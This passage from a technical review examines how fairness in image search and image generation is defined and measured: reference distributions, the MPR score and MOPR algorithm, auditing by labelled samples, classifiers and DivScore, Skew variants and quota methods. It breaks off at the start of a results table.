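"Indian" is a single category in several face collections, although it covers more than a billion people. In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a collection with equal numbers of women and men from each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories. They then used CLIP-style networks, which score how well a picture fits a text, to rank faces for the query "Indian person", and counted where the top 500 came from.

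If the 500 faces were split equally, each state or territory would supply about 14, and any five together about 69. For several families of networks, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat together supplied 220 to 250. The north-eastern states of Nagaland, Mizoram, Sikkim, Tripura and Arunachal Pradesh typically supplied one to three each. A results page could therefore meet a target for Indian people while showing almost nobody from the north-east.

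The collection has its own weaknesses. Many of its state labels come from the person's birthplace, which may not match their ethnic group. For states with too few pictures, Mohsin and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as the state's name followed by "woman face", so those pictures may reflect the search engine's stereotypes. They also added altered copies of existing pictures, which add no new people. Some of these copies have shifted colours, which makes the collection unsuitable for studying skin tone. Still, these flaws seem unlikely to explain the wide gap between Rajasthan and Nagaland.

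People grouped under the label differ by more than state. Mohsin and colleagues also name religion and caste as main axes of bias in India, and a viewer usually cannot see caste in a portrait.

### What two labels leave out

A set with equal numbers of women and men and of fair- and dark-skinned people could consist entirely of slim, non-disabled people under 40. "Balanced by presented gender and skin tone" would therefore be a more accurate description of it than "diverse".

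Adding more labels soon becomes impractical. Two genders and two skin tones make four groups, or about 12 pictures each in a page of 50. With three age bands, three body types and a yes-or-no label for disability, there are 72 groups, so most would have one picture or none. A control set of 24 images could not include every group.

Some of these attributes are also hard to see. Wheelchair use is visible, but deafness and chronic pain usually are not. Religion shows only when someone wears a sign of it, such as a headscarf or a turban. A control set can represent disabled or religious people only through such signs, so it would favour the people who most visibly match viewers' expectations and miss the rest.

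## What counts as balanced representation?

After choosing which groups to count, researchers must decide what share of the pictures each group should get. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible benchmarks for the share of women among pictures of US chief executives. Women hold 33.0% of these jobs, make up 49.8% of US residents, and would get 50% under equal shares. A page with 40% women therefore has too many by the first benchmark and too few by the other two. When Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to invent a US chief executive 30 times each, 77% to 100% of each model's characters were women, above all three benchmarks.

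The reference distribution is the mix of groups that results are meant to match. Researchers have used equal shares, workforce shares, population shares, the shares in the collection being searched, and mixes that deliberately counter stereotypes.

### Equal shares or workforce shares?

Equal shares need no workforce statistics, so they work for queries such as "person" that don't name an occupation. They also avoid passing existing inequality on to viewers. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeatedly seeing evenly split results could shift people's ideas of who does a job, and that people might then rate such results higher again.

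One objection to an evenly split page is that it misinforms people about the job, but the error from a single page is probably small. By Kay's estimate of how much pictures influence viewers, seeing a "CEO" page with 50% women instead of an accurate one with 27% would raise someone's guess of the share of CEOs who are women by less than two percentage points.

A stronger objection is that equal shares depend on how people draw the categories. Suppose a page gives 20% each to White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people. If someone splits "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian, each of the six categories gets 16.7%, and the total Asian share rises to 33%, although the population has not changed. Similarly, adding a non-binary category to women and men would give non-binary people a third of all pictures. Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to treating categories as equals instead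 of people, which gives each member of a small category more weight than each member of a large one.

Balance can mean matching each group's share of the workforce, so that employment statistics set the proportions. Kay and colleagues call this the reality model. It gives viewers accurate information, and adopting it in 2013 would have required only small changes to Google's results that users would hardly have noticed.

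Zheng and colleagues object that the workforce is a product of unequal schooling, barriers to hiring and discrimination. Accurate statistics on who holds a job don't by themselves set a standard for pictures. They accept workforce shares when the declared aim is to reproduce a workforce, for example in a simulation.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared image generators with the Finnish workforce and found that one of them, Ideogram, represented both genders fairly. In Ideogram's pictures, women were 98.3% of the people in jobs where they hold over 90% of positions, and 7.6% in jobs where they hold under 10%. The pictures met the target of matching the workforce, but they were about as segregated as the labour market. The job groups could also differ in another country.

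Labour statistics use racial categories, but Nizam and Davis (2026) caution in *Who Defines Fairness?* that meeting a racial target does not guarantee any particular mix of skin tones.

### Population, collection or counter-stereotype

Zheng and colleagues defend population shares as the standard for balanced representation in three steps. First, an invented chief executive is not a real person, so only the mix across many such characters can be wrong. Second, a request for a chief executive "in the United States" names a place, so its residents are the people whose representation matters. Third, without a reason to count some residents more than others, each gets equal weight. The mix of characters should therefore match the population's, whatever the job.

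They acknowledge that the second step is an assumption, and it is weaker for search than for invented characters. A search engine mostly returns photographs that already exist, and a user may reasonably take them as evidence of who does the job. Many queries also name no place, so someone has to choose which population the results should match. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses the world population, which is about 11% White, and reports that three of eight image generators produced over 80% White faces. By that standard, a page of 50 pictures should include five or six White people, whether the user is in Finland or Nigeria.

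Population shares make more sense than equal shares for some attributes. If disabled people are sorted into wheelchair users and people with other disabilities, equal shares would require half of the disabled people pictured to use wheelchairs. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used these two groups in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, but took the reference shares from US health statistics. By that measure, all three generators they tested showed too many wheelchair users.

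A search engine can also aim to match the collection it searches. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) measures this with Skew@100. For each group, it divides the group's share of the top 100 results by its share of the collection, takes the logarithm, and keeps the largest deviation from zero. This separates imbalance added by the search method from imbalance already in the collection, and the target is usually achievable. But it treats the collection's imbalance as correct. If 20% of the pictures in a collection show women, results with 20% women score a perfect 0, and results with 50% women score 0.92.

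Finally, a target can go against stereotypes on purpose. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compares pictures on four platforms with labour statistics and suggests giving credit for errors that challenge a stereotype. For instance, the New York Times website showed a lower proportion of women among nurses than there is in the profession, which may have been an attempt at more equal coverage. The best argument for this approach is that viewers bring stereotypes with them, so a page that matches reality may not offset them.

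Deciding how far to correct is difficult. Zheng and colleagues argue that a corrective rule is only an intention until it specifies which groups it favours, by how much, on what basis, and at the expense of which others. The anti-stereotypical share doesn't limit the correction, since a page of only male nurses would score 100%. QS-balanced did overshoot in female-dominated jobs.

For gender, an equal split is almost identical to the population share, so the main dispute is whether to aim for about half or for the workforce share. For race, all the targets can differ widely from one another.

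### Multi-Group Proportional Representation

Oesterling and colleagues designed a score that works with any of these targets, called Multi-Group Proportional Representation (MPR). It uses functions that describe groups by giving each picture a number, such as +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. For a class C of such functions,

MPR = the largest value, over all functions c in C, of | average of c in the results − average of c in the reference distribution |

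The score is 0 when the results match the reference on every function in the class, and high when at least one group is far from its target.

Oesterling and colleagues cite the CEO example with rounded figures of 10 women among the top 100 results and 28% women in the job. If a single gender function assigns +1 to women and −1 to men, the results average (10 − 90)/100 = −0.8. The score is the absolute difference between this average and the reference average. Equal shares average 0, so the score is 0.8. A workforce with 28% women averages 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, so the score is 0.36. Each score is twice the gap in women's share, which is 40 percentage points against equal shares and 18 against the workforce.

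The table applies the same calculation to other targets. The collection figure is the share of women among the labelled pictures in Celis and Keswani's occupation collection, and the counter-stereotype swaps the workforce's shares of women and men.

| Target | Women in the target | Score for 10 women in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.80 |
| US population | 49.8% | 0.80 |
| US chief executives, older figure | 28% | 0.36 |
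| US chief executives, newer figure | 33.0% | 0.46 |
| Labelled pictures in the occupation collection | 42% | 0.64 |
| Reversed workforce | 72% | 1.24 |

The pictures are the same in every row. If more women became chief executives, a search engine could get a worse score without changing its results.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of switching targets on a larger scale. Six language models wrote 51,840 short texts about characters in 12 places and six roles. For the half of the prompts that asked for the character's background, the researchers compared the mix of race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with population shares, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Against equal shares, they scored between 0.46 and 0.56. Scores for individual combinations of place, role and attribute moved by about 0.3 on average, but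 some rose and others fell, so the models' overall scores changed less. In this test, the choice of target made a large difference to the results for a single query but hardly changed the ranking of the models, with only the bottom two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max, swapping places.

### Balanced by gender and by skin tone, but not by both

A page of four pictures might show two dark-skinned men and two fair-skinned women. Half of the people are women and half have dark skin, so the page is balanced on each attribute separately, but it shows no dark-skinned women and no fair-skinned men.

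Whether MPR detects this depends on the class of functions. Give each picture a gender value (+1 for women, −1 for men) and a skin-tone value (+1 for dark, −1 for fair). A linear function multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results:

c = a × gender + b × skin tone

Both values average 0 over the four pictures, so every linear function of them averages 0. The average is also 0 in a reference with equal numbers of all four groups, so the MPR score for linear functions is 0, a perfect result.

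A function that is +1 for dark-skinned women and fair-skinned men, and −1 for everyone else, also averages 0 in the reference. But every picture on the page has the value −1, so the score is 1, the worst possible against an even reference. A linear function cannot take these values because it adds the effects of gender and skin tone separately, but a decision tree can split people by gender and then by skin tone, and give each combination its own value.

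### Curated datasets as large control sets

For one attribute, the reference is a number that someone can type in, such as 28% women. With many attributes and combinations, there are too many numbers to list, so Oesterling and colleagues estimate them from a curated dataset sampled to follow the reference distribution. This dataset is in effect a large control set, but MPR needs only the average of each function over all of it, whereas QS-balanced compares candidates with one control image at a time.

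Those averages have to be accurate, which takes many pictures. To keep the error in the score below ε, Oesterling and colleagues require at least

32 × VC / ε² pictures, plus a smaller term

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the complexity of a class of functions as the largest number of pictures that the functions can split into two groups in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 32 × 10 / 0.01 = 32,000 pictures. The smaller term adds about 1,000 if the estimate should hold for 1,000 queries with 95% confidence. The published proof drops a logarithm from the inequality it starts with, and restoring that logarithm raises the requirement to about 80,000 pictures.

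Celis and Keswani's control sets had 8 to 24 pictures. These sizes conflict less with the bound than they appear to, because the bound covers the worst error over a whole class of functions, and Oesterling and colleagues call it conservative. For a single attribute, about 400 randomly drawn pictures keep the error below 0.1 in 95% of cases. With 24, the error could reach 0.4, or 20 percentage points in the share of women.

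A small control set avoids this error only for the attributes that someone balances by hand.

Oesterling and colleagues mostly used FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. For each query, their curated dataset was the 10,000 FairFace pictures that best matched it, which makes the target specific to the query. This could bring back the stereotype the method is meant to correct. If the embedding places men's faces closer to "programmer", the 10,000 best matches will contain a larger share of men than FairFace as a whole, and so will the target.

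A query-specific reference is still useful when the query has a factual answer. Jung and colleagues asked image generators for a programmer of the ENIAC, an early electronic computer whose six original programmers were women, and compared the output with the top 100 Google results for the same words. A generator adjusted to produce equal numbers of women and men scored 0.03 against an even reference and 0.32 against Google's pictures (lower is closer), so it showed too few women by the historical standard. Jung and colleagues describe the Google reference as women only, but the scores don't fit that. Against a women-only reference, an evenly split set would score 1 (or 0.5 if men counted as 0 instead of −1). Either some of Google's pictures showed men or the classifier that labelled them made mistakes.

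### How MOPR selects pictures

Oesterling and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that keeps the MPR score of the results below a chosen limit, called Multi-Group Optimized Proportional Retrieval (MOPR). It works as follows:

1. Select the pictures most similar to the query, for example 50.
2. Search the class for the function with the largest gap between these pictures and the curated dataset.
3. If the gap is within the limit, stop.
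4. Otherwise, add a constraint that this function's average in the results must be close to its average in the curated dataset.
5. Select the 50 most similar pictures that satisfy all the constraints so far, and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses an ordinary regression to find the feature that best distinguishes the results from the reference. For "engineer", the first round might find too few women and the second too few Black people. The earlier constraints stay in force, so correcting for race cannot undo the correction for gender. To save time, step 5 lets the algorithm select fractions of pictures, then keeps the 50 pictures with the largest fractions. Oesterling and colleagues found that this rounding does little harm unless the limit is very small.

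One test of MOPR used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender, age and race, with ten occupations as queries and 50 pictures per query. The curated dataset had equal numbers of every group, so with two genders and five racial categories, each combination should get 10% of the results, or five pictures. The racial category "Other" includes Latino and Middle Eastern people.

| Group | Relevance alone | MOPR with linear functions | MOPR with decision trees |
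|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 21.2% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| White women | 17.2% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Black men | 13.2% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Black women | 6.6% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| Asian men | 10.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Asian women | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Indian men | 21.2% | 11.8% | 10.2% |
| Indian women | 2.8% | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| Other men | 1.4% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| Other women | 1.6% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| All women | 32.2% | 50.0% | 49.6% |

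With linear functions, every query returned exactly 50% women and exactly 20% of each racial category. Results were balanced for gender and race separately, which Oesterling and colleagues present as exact equal representation, but not for combinations of the two. There were over 50% more White women than White men, and almost twice as many Asian men as Asian women. The four-picture example had the same gap. Linear functions constrain only the total for each attribute, so within those totals the algorithm picks whichever pictures best fit the query.

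Decision trees with up to three questions brought every combination of gender and race to between 8.8% and 11.0%. The totals were no longer exact, with racial categories ranging from 18.4% to 21.6%, probably because the algorithm has to meet many more constraints with the same 50 pictures. Since the paper's main aim is balance across combinations, the decision tree results are better evidence for the method than the results the paper features most prominently.

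The linear version kept 90% of the similarity to the query achieved by ranking on relevance alone. Oesterling and colleagues' version of MMR kept 80%, and only 35% of its results were women. Kong and colleagues' method, which selects pictures in male-female pairs, kept 94%, but 41% of its results were women and under 3% were in the "other" category. These comparisons favour MOPR because it directly optimises the score the researchers used to compare the methods.

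### How fine should the groups be?

Finer groups reveal more gaps, but Jung and colleagues cite a set of 27 attributes that produces over 7 billion combinations, far too many to measure one by one. They therefore limit the depth of a decision tree, which is the number of attributes it can combine to define a group. With a limit of two, MPR checks every pair of attributes, such as age and gender, but ignores combinations of three or more.

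Jung and colleagues also show that balancing only one attribute can leave an image generator unbalanced when several are measured together. They compared balancing methods on portraits of people in jobs such as nurse and taxi driver. FairDiffusion, which corrects only gender, reduced the MPR score for gender from 1.18 to 0.27, but the score covering gender, age and race fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. Training the generator directly to lower its MPR reduced the two scores to 0.08 and 0.25, and the pictures matched the prompts almost as well as before. The scores are useful only for comparing methods. By the published definition, a generator that produced only one gender should score 1 against an even split, so 1.18 must come from a different scale.

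Recent work has continued to test combinations of gender with skin tone or race. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) tests image retrieval with four groups defined by gender and light or dark skin. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a way to train an image generator on five racial categories and two genders together, and counts how many of the ten combinations appear in each batch of 16 pictures.

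Coverage of this kind is a different goal from matching proportions. A generator that produced all ten combinations with equal probability would show, on average, only about eight of them in 16 pictures. A search engine chooses its pictures as a set, so it could include all ten every time if the collection has suitable pictures. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, a guaranteed minimum is an incomplete target. Someone still has to decide which groups it covers and how to divide the other six pictures.

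## How can balance be measured when images carry no labels?

To check a search engine's results against any target, an auditor needs to know how many of the people pictured belong to each group. The auditor can have people label a random sample of the pictures, run a classifier over all of them, or compare the collection with a small labelled control set. Keswani and Celis proposed the third method, which they called DivScore, as an inexpensive way to audit many collections.

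One measure of balance is disparity, the share of one group minus the share of the other. A collection with 70% women and 30% men has a disparity of 0.4, and an even one has 0. If the disparity is d, the share of women is (1 + d)/2, so an error of 0.1 in the disparity is an error of five percentage points in that share.

### Labelling a random sample

If the true share of women is p and people label n randomly chosen pictures, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

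√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an evenly split collection and 50 labels, the standard error is 0.07, so about 95% of samples give an estimate within 14 percentage points of the truth. About 385 labels reduce that margin to 5 points. The size of the collection hardly matters, since 385 labels work about as well for ten million pictures as for ten thousand.

Small groups are harder to measure from a sample. Dark-skinned women made up 3% of Celis and Keswani's occupation pictures. A sample of 50 would typically contain one or two of them, and about one sample in five would contain none. Even with 385 labelled pictures, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 4.7%.

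### Running a classifier

A classifier can label every picture in a collection, which removes sampling error, and labelling each further collection costs almost nothing. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled about 200 million people in a web collection used to train image models. They trained a classifier mostly on sample pictures that three AI models had labelled the same way. On held-out pictures it was 97.2% accurate for gender and 87.4% for race or ethnicity.

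Those figures overstate accuracy, because the held-out pictures were also limited to ones on which the three models had agreed, which removed most of the hard cases. On two other collections, accuracy for gender was 95% and 90%. For race, the researchers compared the classifier with two human raters on 648 pictures. It agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.638 against 0.654), so a better classifier could not remove much of the remaining disagreement.

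A small error rate can still distort the estimated share. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators and compared the counts with those of several classifiers. If a classifier recognises a fraction a of women and a fraction b of men correctly, then on average

measured share of women = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

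In one set of faces, 64.2% were women. The best classifier correctly identified 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men. At those rates, misclassifying women as men should lower the measured share of women by 3.4 percentage points, and misclassifying men as women should raise it by 0.6, giving 61.4%. The measured share was 61.0%.

Such errors usually pull the estimate towards an even split, so a skewed collection looks more balanced than it is. In a test on age, 90% of the pictures belonged to one of two age groups, but a classifier with accuracies of 75% and 85% on the two groups estimated that group's share at 69%. When the true split is even and both error rates are equal, the mistakes cancel out, so even a poor classifier gives the right split.

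Solving the formula for p corrects the estimate:

p = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For the faces above, this gives 0.593/0.930, or 63.8%, very close to the true share. The correction needs accuracies measured on similar pictures, and it amplifies random error when the classifier is weak, because the denominator is then small. Teo and colleagues point out that some methods for balancing image generators had reported relative improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, smaller than the best classifier's relative error on gender in their own test, which was about 5%.

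*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests its classifier on 1,832 generated faces and takes the group named in the prompt, such as "Black women", as the correct label. This check is weaker than it looks because it assumes that each face matches its prompt.

### Correcting a classifier with a sample

Researchers can also combine human labels with a classifier's. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses a technique for this called prediction-powered inference, which would work the same way for pictures. Suppose a classifier marks 40% of 10,000 pictures as showing women. People then label a random 400 of the 10,000 and find women in 36%, while the classifier found women in 41% of the same 400. The classifier overcounts by 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 35%. If the classifier and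 the people disagreed on one picture in ten, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the 400 human labels alone.

The Twitter study calculates a separate correction for each political camp because a classifier may make different mistakes on each. An image audit might need separate corrections for nurses and engineers for the same reason, which would multiply the amount of labelling needed.

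When a classifier misses members of a small group, the misses are especially hard to count because they are scattered among far more correctly classified cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of AI-labelled postings, gives an example in which a random sample of 250 contains only about 18 such misses.

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, took a related approach to face collections, training a network on a limited number of human labels and building its error rate into the statistical tests. Their three labellers could not reliably separate types III and IV on the Fitzpatrick skin scale, so the study merged the two.

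### How DivScore works

DivScore avoids labelling the collection at all:

1. Assemble a labelled control set, normally with equal numbers of women and men.
2. Calculate the average similarity among the female control images, among the male ones, and between the two groups.
3. Calculate the average similarity of the collection to the female control images, and then to the male ones.
4. Rescale each result so that the between-group similarity becomes 0 and the within-group similarity becomes 1.
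5. Subtract the men's score from the women's. The difference is the estimated disparity.

Suppose that the similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.4 between them, and that the collection's average similarity is 0.54 to the female control images and 0.46 to the male ones. Then

women's score = (0.54 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.7

men's score = (0.46 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3

The estimated disparity is 0.4, which means 70% women and 30% men.

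The calculation works because a collection's average similarity is the average of its groups' similarities, weighted by each group's share of the pictures. If 70% of the pictures show women, the average similarity to the female control images should be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. The rescaled scores therefore estimate the two shares and should add up to 1. Keswani and Celis do not use this as a check, but an auditor could take a sum far from 1 as a warning that the control set does not suit the collection.

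### Portraits and full-body scenes

DivScore relies on the assumption that, within each group z, pictures x follow the same distribution in the control set and the collection:

p_control(x | z) = p_data(x | z)

The estimate fails when this does not hold. Suppose the control set in the example above consists of portraits, while the collection shows people at full length in busy scenes, and 70% of them are women. No scene looks much like a portrait, so a picture might have a similarity of 0.25 to the control images of its own gender and 0.22 to the others. The collection's average similarity is then 0.241 to the female control images and 0.229 to the male ones. The scores are about −0.80 and −0.86, so the estimated disparity is 0.06 and DivScore would give 53% women instead of 70%. The two scores add up to about −1.65, so the check would have detected the problem.

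Milder mismatches may do little harm. Keswani and Celis tested DivScore on 29 subsets of the celebrity photographs in CelebA, each defined by an attribute such as eyeglasses. With one adaptive control set, chosen to separate the groups well, the estimates were close to the truth for almost every subset. But the test and control images were all celebrity photographs from the same source.

### What the error theorem guarantees

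Keswani and Celis prove a limit on DivScore's error. In words, the collection's similarity to one half of the control set minus its similarity to the other half is proportional to the true disparity, within a margin that shrinks as the control set grows. In symbols, with a probability of about 90%,

difference in similarity = (μ_same − μ_diff) × d ± delta × (μ_same + μ_diff)

delta = √(6 × ln(20 × N) / (m × min(μ_diff, gamma)))

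Here d is the true disparity, N is the number of images in the collection and m is the number of control images. μ_same and μ_diff are the average similarities within and between groups, and gamma is the difference between these two averages.

For gender in the parliamentary portraits, gamma was 0.35. With 500 pictures and 50 control images, delta is √(55.3/17.5), or about 1.8. The margin on the disparity is delta multiplied by (μ_same + μ_diff)/(μ_same − μ_diff), which is never below 1. The study's similarity scale runs from 0 to 2 and should average about 1, so this factor is about 6 and the margin is about ±10. Disparity can only range from −1 to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. By the same formula, a margin of ±0.2 would take about 130,000 control images. Keswani and Celis put the limit at 5 and agree that it is far too loose.

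One reason is that the proof requires a condition to hold for each of the 500 pictures, although DivScore uses only their average. The proof also assumes that every picture of a woman has the same expected similarity to the female control images, which is true only on average.

### Results for gender and skin tone

In practice, the gender estimates stayed close to the truth whatever the share of women in the collection. Keswani and Celis set aside 200 of the 1,270 parliamentary portraits for control sets. From the rest they built collections of 500 with 0% to 100% women, and repeated the experiment 100 times with control sets of 50. They give 0.5 as the upper limit of the observed error in disparity, equivalent to 25 percentage points in the share of women, though typical errors were smaller.

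For skin tone, the average estimate over many control sets was close to the true value, but single estimates varied too much for any one to be reliable. Some of the study's error bars extended past ±1.5, outside the range of possible disparities.

Much of the difference comes from the rescaling step, which divides by the gap between within-group and between-group similarity. That gap was 0.35 for gender and 0.08 for skin tone. A chance increase of 0.01 in the collection's similarity to one half of the control set therefore moves the estimated disparity by about 0.03 for gender and 0.125 for skin tone.

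An independent test by Teo and colleagues was less favourable. They applied DivScore to generated faces, with real celebrity photographs as the control set, and compared it with a classifier that used the same type of network, VGG-16.

| Method | Share of women | Share of the larger hair-colour group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from people | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| VGG-16 classifier | 53.2% | 60.3% |
| DivScore | 55.0% | 58.2% |
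| VGG-16 classifier, corrected | 63.6% | 64.0% |

DivScore and the uncorrected classifier both erred towards an even split, by similar amounts. Correcting the classifier removed nearly all of its error. Teo and colleagues had already improved DivScore by retraining the network on celebrity faces, because the original version did badly on black hair, but the retrained version still performed poorly on vaguer attributes such as "young" and "attractive". Retraining also needs labelled pictures, which weakens the case for a method meant to save on labels.

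### When a random sample costs too much

In the portrait experiment, labelling 50 random pictures from each collection gave lower errors for skin tone than DivScore with a random control set. The error from labelling a random sample depends only on the number of labels and the true share. Labelling does not use the similarity function, so it works as well for skin tone as for gender, provided that people can judge both.

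Labelling a sample by hand has to be repeated for every new collection. Auditing the results for 96 occupations, at 50 pictures each, takes 4,800 labelled pictures, while DivScore can use the same 50 control images for all of them. Repeating the audit every week for a year would take about 250,000 labelled pictures. Keswani and Celis suggest a browser plugin that estimates the gender balance of any Google results page, which would be impossible with human labels.

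They also object that a sample goes out of date when pictures enter or leave the collection. This is a smaller problem, since an auditor can drop the removed pictures from the sample and label the same fraction of the new ones.

For a single collection, the two methods can each require 50 labels, and the random sample is the safer choice. DivScore makes most sense for many collections of the same kind of picture when no good classifier exists for the attribute. Even then, the similarity function has to separate the groups, and it often fails on the same attributes that classifiers do.

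### What a Skew of zero means

Recent papers on image retrieval usually report a version of Skew, the logarithm of a group's share of the results divided by its share of the collection. A score of 0 means only that the search added no imbalance to what was already in the collection, so viewers can still see mostly men. Papers report an average over queries. Some use absolute values, so that under-representation counts as well. Others, including *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, take the largest positive value and call it MaxSkew. In that paper, an unmodified search model had a MaxSkew of 0.203 for gender on one collection, so the over-represented gender's share of the results was typically about 1.2 times its share of the collection.

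Papers also use the same name for measures that compare results against different references. The table shows how three of these measures score results with 30% and 50% women.

| Measure | Reference | Results with 30% women | Results with 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew on a collection with 30% women | 30% women | 0 | 0.51 |
| MaxSkew on a gender-balanced collection | 50% women | 0.34 | 0 |
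| Skew for image generators | 50% women | 70 | 50 |

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) uses a gender-balanced test set, so matching the collection's gender proportions is the same as showing equal numbers of each gender. For image generators, the measure is the percentage of pictures showing the more common gender, so the ideal value is 50. *DebFilter* (2026) reports a best score of 62.1 on this scale. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* uses the name Skew for both the search and generator measures.

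A balance score also depends on how many results it covers. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) calculates MaxSkew over the top 1,000 results, while users mostly see the first page or two. Men could fill the first 20 places without changing the score much.

Small differences in Skew mean little. In one comparison in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, the two best methods scored 0.070 and 0.074, but the scores varied by about 0.06 between runs.

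### Asking people to judge the whole page

Raters can judge a set of results as a whole instead of labelling individuals. Srinivasan and colleagues had raters compare diversified pages with pages ranked by relevance alone. The study's score is the percentage of pages rated more diverse minus the percentage rated less diverse.

Asking raters which of two pages is more diverse covers attributes that nobody listed in advance, such as a wheelchair or a style of dress, and it assigns no one a gender or race. But an auditor can't use it to check whether a page meets a target such as 50% women, because it only compares one page with another. A method that improves 60% of pages and worsens 40% gets the same score, +20, as one that improves 20% and leaves the rest unchanged. Raters also give more weight to gender than to skin tone, so a page of light-skinned women and men could beat a page of men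 with varied skin tones. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge a group's diversity partly by how its members relate to their own identity, so the choice of raters can affect the result.

### Judging a method by its own similarity function

An audit can also be circular. QS-balanced selects pictures close to its control images, and DivScore measures how close pictures are to control images. If both use the same control set and embeddings, the results will tend to score as balanced on DivScore whether or not they are.

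Suppose QS-balanced selects 25 pictures for the female control images and 25 for the male ones, but the similarity function misclassifies long-haired men as women. If 10 of the 25 "female" pictures show men, only 15 of the 50 people (30%) are women. DivScore has the same error and gives an almost even split. A new control set would not help much if the embeddings stayed the same.

Measures of relevance can have this problem too. To score how well their results fitted an occupation, Celis and Keswani used the same kind of similarity that their algorithms had used to select those results. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* acknowledges that its guarantee of preserved quality holds only within the embedding space, so it also tests whether searching with a caption still finds the matching picture.

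Evaluations that rely on human judgments can also be circular, though less severely. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the same pool of eight annotators provided the judgments that trained the method's embedding and then compared the pages the method produced. The method may have learned these raters' sense of diversity, so other people might see less improvement. Having new raters label a random sample of the results would be a more independent test.

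## What other ways are there to balance image results?

Control sets are one of several ways to change the mix of people in image results. The alternatives differ mostly in the information they require about the people pictured. Some require a group label for every picture, some use labels only while the method is being built, and others replace labels with text or with people's judgments of who looks alike.

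### Quotas on known labels

A quota fixes the number of places for each group in advance. Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, combined quotas with a determinantal point process (DPP), which picks sets at random but favours varied ones. The chance of picking a set is proportional to a determinant, a number that grows as the embeddings in the set point in more different directions. For two embeddings of length 1,

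determinant = 1 − similarity²

A pair of near-duplicate images with a similarity of 0.96 gets a score of 0.08 and a pair of unrelated images gets 1, so the DPP picks the unrelated pair about 13 times as often. As with MMR, the images may vary in their scenery rather than in the people shown. Celis and colleagues therefore set quotas for each group, rule out every set of images that breaks them, and leave the relative odds of the remaining sets unchanged. The quotas can follow any target, such as equal shares or the collection's own mix.

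Drawing exactly from this distribution takes too much computation, so they use an approximation:

1. Choose a group that still has places left.
2. Pick one of its pictures at random, with longer vectors more likely to be picked.
3. From every remaining vector, subtract the part that points the same way as the chosen picture's.
4. Repeat until all the places are full.

Step 3 shortens the vectors of pictures similar to the one just chosen, so they are less likely to be chosen later. This applies across groups, so choosing a picture of a woman in a laboratory also lowers the odds of choosing one of a man in a similar laboratory. The quotas always hold exactly, but the guarantee for variety is much weaker. Even in the best case, with 20 women and 20 men, it only ensures that no set comes up more than about 10³⁶ times as often as it should.

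Experiments by Celis and colleagues are more reassuring about how quotas affect variety. They collected Google pictures with searches such as "Scientist Male" and "Painter Female", varied the share of men in the pool from 10% to 50%, and selected 40 pictures at a time. Sets selected with equal quotas were not significantly less varied than those selected by a DPP without quotas. Sampling men and women separately, without applying step 3 across both groups, gave less variety. On US census records, equal quotas raised the share of people outside the "Caucasian" category from 14.3% to 50%, while the logarithm of the determinant fell from 487 to 476, about one standard deviation.

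These tests don't show how quotas affect relevance, because the determinant has no term for the query and every picture already showed a scientist or a painter. The labels also came from the search words. Web collections seldom have labels, which is why Celis and Keswani turned to control sets. Where reliable labels exist, a quota is better for reaching a target proportion. QS-balanced returned 35% women from an evenly split control set, which an equal quota would not allow.

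### Quotas on predicted labels

Kong and colleagues apply a gender quota after the search has scored the pictures, adding men and women in pairs. Their method separately ranks pictures of men, pictures of women and pictures with no clear gender. At each step it compares the average score of the best remaining man and woman with that of the best remaining neutral picture, and adds whichever is higher. If the best man scores 0.30, the best woman 0.24 and the best neutral picture 0.28, the pair averages 0.27, so the neutral picture goes in first.

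The table compares their gender results on the occupation pictures with those for skin tone and for rival methods. The gap is again the difference between the two groups as a fraction of all 100 results. Recall is the share of an occupation's Google pictures that the search found.

| Method | Gender gap | Recall | Skin-tone gap | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
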